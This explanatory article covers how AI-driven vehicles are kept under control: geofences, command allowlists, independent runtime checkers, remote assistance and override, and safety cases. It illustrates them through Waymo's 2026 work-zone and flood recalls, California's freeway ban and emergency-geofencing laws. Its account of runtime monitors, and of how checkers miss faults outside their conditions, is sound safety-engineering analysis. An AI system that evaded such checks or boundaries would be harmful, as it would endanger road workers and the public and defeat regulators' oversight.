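# Assurance of AI-controlled transport: geofences, permitted commands, human override and safety evidence

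## How AI-directed vehicles are commanded and limited

In AI-directed transport, software chooses the trip, route or movements of a car, train or drone, often with nobody aboard who could take over. The form most people encounter is the robotaxi, a taxi without a driver. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports driving more than 200 million miles with no human at the wheel. It has told California's Public Utilities Commission that its fleet serves tens of thousands of paid driverless trips a day in the state. The passenger chooses only the destination. Several programs make the decisions after that, and operators limit each program separately because each can fail in its own way.

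Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Robotaxis are Level 4. At this level, the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together do all the driving, works only in stated conditions but never needs a person to take over within them. In a chart, SAE (2022) gives a local driverless taxi as an example of Level 4 and notes that the car may have no pedals or steering wheel.

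Engineers call those stated conditions the operational design domain (ODD). California's regulations, which Waymo (2026) quotes in stating its own ODD, define the term by geographic area, roadway type, speed range and environmental conditions such as weather and darkness. Much of what follows covers how to keep a vehicle inside its ODD and what to do when it leaves.

### One trip, from request to arrival

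When a rider requests a trip, a central dispatch system assigns one of the fleet's cars. It can pick a car with a dirty sensor or accept a destination where the ADS cannot drive. A readiness check guards against the first error. SAE's table of roles, as reproduced in *Level of Driving Automation*, a guide from the law firm site Simmons Wavelength, makes this check the dispatcher's duty before the ADS engages. A geofence, which is a mapped boundary that software stops the vehicle from crossing in either direction, guards against the second. According to *Waymo Zones*, an older page for the public from Let's Talk Autonomous Driving, the geofence acts twice before the car moves, because riders cannot select a destination outside Waymo's approved area and the software will not create a route that leaves it.

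The orders that dispatch sends to the car need a limit as well, since a faulty or hijacked dispatch system could otherwise send anything. A command allowlist is a closed list of the commands a system may issue, with the permitted values and conditions for each; the receiving software rejects everything else. A list for dispatch might permit "go to this pickup point", provided the point lies inside the service area, and contain no steering commands. A list of forbidden commands would instead let through any harmful command that its designers had not anticipated. A permitted command can still be wrong for the moment, so the safety of an allowlist depends heavily on the conditions attached to each entry.

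Next, a router picks the roads. The quickest route may run through a street that flooded an hour ago or that the police have just closed, and a geofence keeps the car out only if someone has added the closure to it. The boundary also needs a margin because a moving car cannot stop instantly. Waymo reserves the right to tighten its limits at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather. It treats its detailed maps as one input among several, and its cars rely on sensors and real-time processing to handle unexpected changes such as sudden detours or temporary stop signs.

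Weather limits are harder to enforce than geographic ones because the car itself has to judge whether conditions are still within its operational design domain (ODD), and it can judge wrongly. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines such an error in hands-off highway driving, a Level 2 feature in which the driver stays responsible. If the perception software wrongly finds that the road meets the ODD's requirements, the feature engages, and drivers take their hands off the wheel on a road that requires hands-on driving. The usual hazard analysis had not classed this function as safety-critical, because the driver keeps control. Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, call for different kinds of sensing to confirm that the car is inside its ODD, and for activation logic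 that errs towards refusal. The case for both measures seems stronger for robotaxis, which have no driver to catch the same mistake.

On the road, the ADS plans manoeuvres, including when to change lane and how wide to pass a parked van. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one part of a large model fuses data from cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) for fast reactions. A slower vision-language model interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead with physically clear lanes around it. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories, the paths the car could follow over the next moments. Some of these trajectories will be bad, and Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, acknowledges in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even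 the best models, with trillions of parameters, still hallucinate. The control at this step is an independent checker, which is separate from the AI and can block or replace its commands.

Low-level control then turns the chosen trajectory into steering and braking. By this time the plan is slightly out of date, and a pedestrian may have stepped into the road since it was checked. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a research system for AI-agent driving, therefore keeps monitoring the scene after a recovery trajectory has passed the full check and gone to the tracking controller. It uses a second set of guards specific to the manoeuvre, and it brakes or replans if a new hazard appears or the manoeuvre stalls.

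A near miss is an event that caused no harm but could have, such as a car braking hard for a cyclist or putting two wheels into a coned-off lane. If near misses cluster after a software change or on one kind of road, the operator can order a rollback, which returns the fleet to an earlier software version or to narrower operating limits. eWeek's *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* reports a rollback to narrower limits. Highway driving stopped for a time after Waymo cars had entered construction zones, alongside a recall of almost the entire fleet.

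### When the car cannot finish the trip alone

When the ADS meets a scene it cannot handle, it should reach a minimal risk condition. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) quotes SAE's definition of this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Waymo claims its cars can do this whenever they meet conditions outside their operating limits.

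A distant person can help the stopped car by remote assistance or by remote driving. In remote assistance, the person gives the ADS information or advice, such as confirming that a lane is closed or setting waypoints around an obstacle, and the ADS keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, note that Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, chose assistance, apparently because it leaves the rest of the ADS untouched and demands less of the hardware and the network. Using the example of a driverless lorry that runs between depots, they reason that remote driving copes better with roadworks and accident scenes, because a remote driver can take over while the lorry is moving. An assistant has to wait until it has stopped, and the stop may hold up traffic. Hans works for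 Vay, which sells remote driving, so the argument calls for some caution, although he and Walter also acknowledge that remote driving depends far more on a stable connection.

Operator override is the broader term for a person's power to stop, redirect or take over an automated vehicle or a whole fleet. But in the shared-control designs that Hans and Walter describe, automatic emergency braking overrides a remote driver whose inputs would cause a collision.

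Brettin and colleagues identified a gap in these arrangements. If a car stops at roadworks outside its ODD and the radio link fails while a remote operator is driving it through, the operator loses control, and no one can count on the ADS to stop the car well because it wasn't designed for that place. They propose allowing teleoperation only where the vehicle can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a system dedicated to that purpose. The operator would then have to prove that equipment on the car works, which looks feasible, rather than that a mobile network will never drop out.

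### A complex part proposes, a simple part checks

The independent checker has a longer record in aviation than on the road. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with an incident from May 2016, when a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A ground-collision system, which the air force had begun fitting less than two years earlier, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The controller that failed was human, but the same arrangement works with an AI in the pilot's place.

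In the general design for limiting an AI-controlled vehicle, a primary controller proposes an action, and a monitor checks the proposal and the vehicle's state against fixed conditions. The action goes through unchanged if the conditions hold; otherwise, a backup controller replaces or modifies it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the same structure in a driving system, where the parts are called the doer, checker and fallback. Railways have used a related safeguard for far longer in interlocking, the signalling logic that blocks conflicting routes.

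The conditions have to account for what will happen next. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer avoid the crash, whatever the command. They therefore distinguish the states in which no harm has occurred from the smaller set in which the vehicle can still avoid it, and a checker has to keep the vehicle in the smaller set. For a car heading straight at a wall, with distance *d*, speed *v* and maximum braking deceleration *a*, their condition reduces to *v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

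Two driving planners that *Mosaic* (2026) combines share a check that brakes at 4.05 metres per second squared if it predicts a collision within 2.0 seconds for which the car would be at fault. The check applies only below 5 metres per second (18 km/h). At that speed the car needs about 3 metres to stop and covers 10 metres in two seconds, so it can stop in time. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) it would need 49 metres but cover only 40, so the same check would brake too late for a stationary obstacle. *Mosaic* removes the speed condition and brakes harder.

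Such a checker is easier to verify than the AI it guards because engineers have to show only that it never lets through an action that breaks its conditions, and that the backup keeps to them. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this proof gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This saves a lot of work for a company that keeps retraining its driving model. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can also replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their case studies, the architecture keeps groups of F-16s from colliding even though the neural networks in control occasionally output unsafe commands. Proofs of this kind apply to a mathematical model of the vehicle, however, and Hobbs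 and colleagues warn that the proofs no longer hold when the real vehicle differs too much from the model. They also want some confidence in the primary controller to begin with.

Waymo describes a separate onboard layer that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". Unlike the simple checker in the textbook design, Waymo calls this layer AI-based. In the company's 2025 account, the decoder that generates trajectories also produces signals for validating them. A learned checker may well catch problems that fixed rules would miss, but simplicity is no longer a reason to trust it. If the planner and checker rely on the same perception, one misreading of the scene could cause errors in both. Waymo does not explain in either post how much the two have in common.

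Even a perfectly verified checker tests only the conditions its engineers wrote into it. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested the effect of this limit in a highway simulator. They gave a car checkpoints to visit, restricted zones to avoid and a fuel budget, then injected faults into its high-level commands that could make it skip a checkpoint or enter a zone without any risk of a crash. They ran each method 108 times. Three checkers that looked only at driving safety, such as collisions and road margins, detected none of the faults. With the best known of them, a Simplex design, the car violated restricted zones as often as with no checker at all (a rate of 0.31). A monitor that also predicted checkpoints, zones and fuel cut that rate to 0.15 and raised the share of completed missions from 0.44 to 0.73. The test favored this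 monitor because the injected faults were the kind its conditions describe, and about a quarter of the missions still failed. The result for the driving-safety checkers is more informative, since a robotaxi with only that protection could drive into a closed street without the checker detecting an error.

The fallback must also be safe in itself, and braking to a stop often is not. In earlier simulations, several of the researchers behind the teleoperation proposal had a remotely driven car lose its connection on an urban road and brake in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and the follower's reaction time and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, warns that a fail-safe manoeuvre might provoke a collision when other road users do not behave as the rules assume. *AutoAgent0*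 acknowledges that when no trajectory passes its check, the system brakes conservatively, with less assurance than a plan that passed. One stopped car is a nuisance, but the problem is larger when a whole fleet faces the same condition at once, as happened in December 2025 when a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights.

### Control and assurance

Geofences, allowlists, checkers and overrides are controls that prevent a bad action or cut it short. Assurance is the grounds for believing that a control works. Hobbs and colleagues define it as justified confidence, based on evidence from development, that a system functions as intended. The term "run time assurance" blurs this distinction, because engineers use it for the checker arrangement, which is a control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) separates controls from assurance.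 Architecture, testing and verification supply evidence before deployment. The runtime layer adds none of that evidence but applies thresholds that come from testing and safety constraints that come from verification.

A geofence may work perfectly without ever being tested, and an operator may have extensive test results for a geofence whose map is a week out of date. Safety evidence covers both verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the system suits its intended use. The collision checkers in Tsai and Hariri's simulation could pass verification and still fail validation for any service that has to stay out of closed streets.

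Evidence about a safety monitor is hard to collect because each intervention changes what happens next. If the monitor makes a car brake, the log does not show whether the car would otherwise have crashed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes one method, which is to record simulated runs of a controller and replay them with the monitor switched on to see whether the accident still occurs. This method is reliable only to the extent that the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

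A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Waymo (2023) describes its own as a formal explanation of how the company determines that a vehicle is safe enough for public roads without a human driver. Waymo also says that it deploys an improved version of its driving system only after using its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk", so the company is assessing its own product.

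The words "stated conditions" limit the argument to the ODD. Miles driven on dry city streets are weak evidence of safety on freeways in the rain, and part of the old evidence stops applying when an operator adds a road type, a city or a few thousand cars. Under a modest rule from California's regulator, a company planning a change that would materially affect the approaches in its Passenger Safety Plan should file an updated plan. Waymo did so in January 2026 when it was preparing to expand its service.

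## Waymo on freeways and flooded roads: limiting where the cars may go

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) publishes a map of where Waymo may carry passengers in Northern California. Lighter shading marks the expansion approved on 21 November 2025 by the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars. The edge of the shading is therefore a legal limit, and software has to keep the cars within it.

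### How software holds a car inside a boundary

A robotaxi's map has a base layer that holds the roads, lane by lane, and further layers that the operator adds, such as the approved service area, current closures and roads that are off limits in heavy rain. The routing program treats the roads as a network of short segments, each with a weight, and searches for the path with the lowest total weight. Route exclusion deletes the forbidden segments from the network, or gives them an infinite weight, so that no route can contain them. An operator can therefore keep its cars off every freeway in a city without changing the software that drives them.

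Route exclusion affects only the planned route, and a car may leave that route when it misses a turn or swerves around a stalled lorry. The car therefore checks its position throughout the drive. It estimates its position from satellite signals and by matching what its sensors detect against the map, and a program tests whether that point is inside the permitted area. One standard test draws a line outwards from the point and counts how many times the line crosses the area's boundary; the point is inside if the count is odd.

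The check has to fire before the car reaches the boundary, by a margin *m* that covers the error in the position estimate (*e*), the distance the car travels before the brakes act (speed *v* times delay *t*) and the braking distance at deceleration *a*:

*m* = *e* + *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A car travelling at 65 mph (29 m/s) with a position error of 1 metre, a delay of half a second and braking at 3 m/s² needs a margin of about 156 metres. The error accounts for 1 metre, the delay for 14.5 metres and the braking for about 140 metres. At 40 mph the same car needs about 63 metres, and at 25 mph about 27. Braking twice as hard would cut the freeway margin to 86 metres, but would increase the risk that the vehicle behind runs into the car. If a slow computer added another half second of delay, the freeway margin would grow by 14.5 metres, far more than a slightly inaccurate position would add.

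Even with the full margin, the car can only stop in a live freeway lane, which is itself dangerous. To leave the freeway, it has to take the last exit before the boundary, which may be kilometres back. The useful place to enforce a freeway closure is therefore usually a ramp.

A position error of one metre matters much more sideways than along the road. US freeway lanes are normally 12 feet (3.7 metres) wide, so a car two metres wide has about 0.85 metres to spare on each side, and that error can put it in the wrong lane. Enforcing a boundary between an open lane and a closed one therefore requires more precise positioning than enforcing a boundary across the whole road. It also requires a map that shows the closure.

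### Closures that are not yet on the map

If a road crew sets out cones at ten in the evening and the closure reaches the cars' maps ten minutes later, a car travelling at 65 mph covers about 17 kilometres in between. Any car within that distance may reach the cones with a map that still shows the lane open, and the geofence will let it through even though it is working correctly. The crew may also start early or close a different lane than planned. A police traffic break, in which patrol cars slow all the traffic behind them, is even harder to handle with a fixed boundary because the closed stretch moves with the patrol cars.

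The car's own sensors then have to find the boundary from nearly the same distance. To stop at 3 m/s² from 65 mph, the ADS must recognise the closure about 155 metres away. At that range, it has to detect the orange objects and also work out that a row of them closes a lane.

A remote assistant can do little to fill this gap. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, says the delay in communication is a serious problem at 70 mph. A car at that speed travels 31 metres for every second that passes before the assistant sees the picture.

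### Freeway service and the spring entries

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to some riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on Freeways in First for US* (2025). It had prepared by driving millions of freeway miles, testing on closed courses and extensively simulating rare events. In eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*, co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov calls freeway driving "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" without a human as backup.

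Work zones became the recurring problem. Waymo describes the spring events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form manufacturers use to report defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. In one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. The road authorities had planned this construction, so a map layer could in principle have excluded those ramps before any car arrived. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures.

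On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that closed the adjacent lane. Waymo says the ADS gave too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the work zone. The first is a planning error, in which the car may have identified the cones correctly but given them too little weight. The second is a perception error, which better priorities would not fix. Waymo doesn't say how many of the seven cars made each error.

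Passenger Elliot Slade described such a ride, from May, in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. His car sped up past construction signs and flashing lights, with police in pursuit, then left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo suspended freeway driving in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami on 19 May. It gave no details of the incidents at the time, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles whose fifth-generation ADS could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. No car had to go to a dealer, because Waymo owns them all and could install the new software itself.

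Waymo only outlined the remedy in the form it submitted on 17 June. An amended version that NHTSA received on 2 July keeps the defect description and incident counts but explains the fix. The new software recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned work earlier and to allow more remote assistance for a car that has entered a zone. The slowing and remote assistance help only after the fence, the map and the sensors have all failed to keep the car out, so Waymo evidently expected some entries to continue. It reports no test results for the remedy in either version.

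The updates ran from 16 to 29 June. Waymo says freeway operations began to resume on 25 June, but *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July. The cars may have driven without paying passengers for the month in between, though Waymo does not say so on the form.

### The November events and California's order

Waymo kept expanding through the summer and added freeway rides in Austin in September. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US-101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in the city tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding a traffic break. Kelety (2026), reporting for the Associated Press, attributes both dates to the DMV. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the car on I-280 briefly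 drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. The order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department found that driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones with workers and equipment present. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the November events followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" after similar incidents on 18 May.

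The ban has no end date. Before it is lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action, with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The order covers only California, but Waymo responded by suspending freeway rides in its other markets too. It told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel.

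California had adopted rules for this kind of partial restriction six months earlier. In *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), published on 28 April, the California DMV announced that it could limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety required it. The same regulations let local emergency officials declare temporary no-entry zones. The advantage of a targeted limit over suspending a permit is that it stops only the operation that caused the concern. Waymo, for example, continued to serve passengers on surface streets throughout California. A regulator that could only suspend the whole permit might hesitate to act on a problem confined to freeways.

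Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes. According to Rivers, it covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, apparently the whole fleet. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three happened after the events on US-101 and I-280 and two days before the DMV's order, so Waymo's own controls had not yet taken its cars off the freeways.

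All eleven incidents happened after Waymo had installed the June remedy across its driverless fleet, so the remedy was incomplete. It may still have had some effect, since Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the autumn than in the spring, and the company has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly. NHTSA is investigating a similar sequence in Waymo's recall over stopped school buses, where most of the violations came after the software update.

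The other November recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand at intersections. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, as Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo completed the update for this recall on 6 November. Hawkins told KJZZ that the company had already sent its fleet an update for the problems behind the freeway ban, but he may have meant this one, because Waymo said on 20 November that it was still working on the closed-lane remedy. Rivers described that remedy as unfinished on 30 November. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways altogether.

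### Does Waymo's reply answer the finding?

Waymo responded to the order by pointing out that the encounters on US-101 "did not involve any injuries or collisions". The parts of its statement that CBS News quotes do not mention the traffic break on I-280. Waymo also says its cars outperform comparable human drivers and greatly reduce crashes that cause injury. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* provides some independent support for an improving trend. Its analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

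This is consistent with the DMV's finding of a hazard, since the DMV did not claim that anyone had been hurt. Waymo's clean record in work zones is also short. The company has reported 13 entries from the spring and 11 from the autumn, none with a collision or injury. If every entry carried a 5 per cent chance of a collision, a risk no road crew would accept, there would still be about a 29 per cent chance of 24 entries without one. Even at 12 per cent, that chance would be nearly 5 per cent. This calculation treats the entries as independent, but seven came on a single day in the Bay Area, so the record is weaker evidence than 24 independent entries would be.

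A low overall crash rate is also weak evidence that the cars are safe in work zones, because they drive very few of their miles among construction workers. A fleet could enter every closed lane it encountered and still have a low crash rate for years. To answer the DMV properly, Waymo would need to report how many freeway closures its cars had encountered since the June update, what share they entered, how fast they drove inside and how close they came to people. Waymo gave none of these figures in its public reply, although it may be giving them to the department.

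The overall record is relevant to a different question, whether the ban makes travel safer. Some passengers will switch to human drivers, and if those drivers crash more often on freeways than Waymo does, the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents. This seems to me Waymo's best argument, but it would need a crash rate for freeways alone. It would also have to address the risk to workers behind the cones, who rely on drivers staying out and, unlike robotaxi passengers, haven't chosen to take that risk.

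### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, the day Waymo's committee began reviewing the Phoenix entries, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car had detected water that it might not be able to cross, but it slowed down without stopping. Waymo describes the event in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), and the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places it in San Antonio, Texas, during severe weather. Waymo describes the defect as affecting higher-speed roads, where the car "may slow but not stop". A vehicle can lose control in deep water.

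The car's perception worked at least partly, since it detected the water, but its response failed. With the half-second delay and gentle braking assumed earlier, a car travelling at 40 mph needs about 62 metres to stop, and more if the wet road reduces its grip. Waymo doesn't report how far away the car was when it detected the flood, so it is unclear whether the car had too little room to stop or chose the wrong action.

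Waymo changed the limits for all 3,791 affected vehicles that same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to bar the cars from higher-speed roads in more of the conditions that raise the risk of flooding. The geofence depends on the weather, so a road may be open to the fleet on a dry morning and closed when a storm approaches, even if no water has collected on it.

The company called these limits an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one. In its reply letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA marked the recall "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has since completed a final remedy.

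CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets despite the interim limits. Those streets may have been slower roads outside the scope of the recall, or the weather controls may have missed them. Either way, Waymo had to extend the exclusion to whole service areas.

### What a boundary can and cannot do

Area limits took effect faster than Waymo's other measures. The flood restrictions reached every affected car on the day of the event, and the May freeway pause began the day after the Bay Area entries. The June software fix took 41 days from the start of the pause to reach the last car. Area limits are also much easier to check, because an engineer can search the permitted network to confirm that it contains no freeway segments. No comparable search can confirm that a car will recognise every arrangement of cones.

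These limits are crude. To keep its cars out of a few closed lanes, Waymo took them off freeways in five markets, which makes some trips longer and others impractical. Weather limits keep cars off roads that would have stayed dry, and a sudden storm or a blocked drain can still flood a road where Waymo allowed driving based on the forecast.

Finer boundaries could recover some of that service. Waymo could exclude only the stretches where a road authority has scheduled work. Each exclusion would begin at the last ramp before the cones and allow extra time in case the crew starts early or finishes late. This should have prevented the six Phoenix entries, provided the schedules were accurate and reached the cars in time. It might also have prevented the Bay Area entries, if those closures were scheduled. It would not have helped in the traffic break on I-280, where the car had to recognise what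 the patrol cars were doing and stay behind them.

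## No-entry zones set by authorities: road emergencies and drone airspace

A road authority can map scheduled work in advance, but not an emergency such as a house fire. The dispatcher who takes the call and the crew that arrives are the first to know which streets cars should avoid, and neither works for the robotaxi company. Since 1 July 2026, California has let them set no-entry zones themselves. Authorities have set such zones for drones for longer, but DJI, the largest drone maker, stopped enforcing them in the United States in January 2025.

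### Emergency geofencing in California

Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law by Assemblymember Phil Ting (text on FindLaw), lets authorities send emergency geofencing messages, which direct driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area because of an emergency. The law defines an emergency as a sudden, unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services, so a parade planned months ahead would not qualify. Emergency dispatchers, peace officers and first responders may all send these messages, and the law's list of senders is open-ended.

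The message must identify a location and give an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. The sender can use any common means of communication and can name a street address, an intersection or coordinates, so a fire captain doesn't have to draw the zone on a screen. The statute gives no radius, so the company has to decide which surrounding streets to close. Two companies could build different zones from the same message, and the captain might not find out until a car enters a street that was meant to be closed.

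Officials also have to arrange the channel beforehand. Once an official gives notice that they want to send messages, the company has 30 business days, about six weeks, to supply the information they need. Assemblymember Ting's office (2024) called the geofencing "opt-in", presumably because of this step. A fire department that has never given notice may therefore have no working channel in an emergency.

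Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the deployment rules announced in April 2026, a company "must issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid" the area within two minutes of receiving the message. The DMV's press release described a stronger rule, under which any car already inside "must exit" and no others may enter. The adopted text is deliberately narrower. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that the draft definition of an "avoidance area" went further than AB 1777, and the department agreed and rewrote it as a duty to issue direction.

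A company can therefore meet the deadline while its cars are still driving around the fire.

### What two minutes allows

At 30 mph a car covers a mile in two minutes, so a robotaxi a mile from a fire when the message arrives could reach the fire before its company has to send it any instructions. City traffic is usually slower, but even at an average of 15 mph a car covers half a mile in that time. On a freeway at 65 mph it covers more than two miles.

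The margin that protects an ordinary geofence doesn't help here, because a car receives no direction until the company sends one. Even if the official doubles the size of the zone, a car half a mile from the fire can keep driving towards it in the meantime. The official's only remedy is to send the message sooner. The law lets dispatchers send messages, so one could go out when the fire engines leave rather than after they arrive. If the engines take four minutes, the company will have had to direct its fleet two minutes before they arrive.

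Leaving also takes time. A car a quarter of a mile inside the boundary needs about a minute to drive out at 15 mph if the streets are open, but a fire engine may block one end and a hose the other. Neither the statute nor the DMV's deployment rules set a deadline for the last car to be out or specify what a car should do when every exit is blocked. "Leave" may then be the wrong command, because a car that keeps turning round to look for a way out causes more trouble than a parked one.

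Other parts of AB 1777 help with such a car. The company must staff an emergency telephone line and answer it within 30 seconds, and each car needs a voice link that connects a nearby official to a remote operator just as quickly. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If a car has an override that someone at the scene can use, police and firefighters must have access to it. Unlike the geofence, which applies to the whole fleet, these tools let the crew deal with one car at a time, but they take up a firefighter's attention.

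### Sanctions

AB 1777 sets no fine for ignoring a message. It bars the DMV from renewing, reinstating or expanding a permit unless the company certifies that it complies with the rules on the telephone line, the voice link and the override. The certification doesn't have to cover the geofencing duty, which is in a separate subdivision.

The DMV's own rules fill most of the gap. The department can impose targeted limits, such as its freeway ban on Waymo, and can also shorten operating hours or require a person in the car. It can suspend or revoke the permit, normally after 30 days' written notice, or immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard. According to the press release, violating a zone could lead to permit restrictions or suspension, "depending on the circumstances of the incident".

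A robotaxi inside a zone is weak evidence that the company broke the rule, because the company may have sent its direction on time and the car may have failed to follow it. The DMV could still act on the broader ground that the cars pose an unreasonable risk. Since July, police have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review.

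### The federal letter of July 2026

One week after California's messages became available, Jonathan Morrison, head of the federal regulator, wrote to every developer of driverless systems. His letter, NHTSA (2026), reports "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders over several months. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison did not say how many incidents had occurred or name any company. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) took Waymo to be the target because it then ran driverless cars in 11 US cities.

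Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", an engineer's term for a system that falls short of its task although no part has broken. He also rejected the defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". His rejection matters for geofencing because a company might otherwise rely on the official's message instead of building a car that can recognise a fire engine. No message exists in the first minutes of an emergency, and for many small incidents nobody will ever send one, so the car has to manage those situations alone.

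The letter created no new rule. Morrison promised to meet with developers by the end of the month and said the agency would keep using its enforcement powers against those that left significant safety concerns unaddressed. A bill in Congress, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would require a 24-hour hotline and, within two years, a federal rule on how automated vehicles must support responders. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the bill is unlikely to advance in this Congress (*California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers*, Legal 500, 2026).

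### What SB 1246 adds from 2028

California passed another law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), keeps the two-minute deadline for directing the fleet and adds a requirement to acknowledge the message to the official who sent it, also within two minutes. The official will then know that the message arrived, but not whether the street is clear.

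A more useful reply would include the number of cars still inside the zone, with a follow-up when the last one has left. Companies should be able to provide this with little extra work, because AB 1777 already requires them to monitor the status of every car on a public road.

SB 1246 requires a company to immediately send a local incident technician, who can drive or tow the car away, whenever an official asks for one or a stranded car obstructs traffic or emergency access. Cities and counties can sue for up to $5,000 for each breach of these dispatch duties. They can also seek up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that interferes with an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when an official requests a technician, so a car could block an ambulance for ten minutes before the request and 25 minutes after it without triggering the larger penalty. Neither penalty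 applies to a late geofencing direction or a missing acknowledgement.

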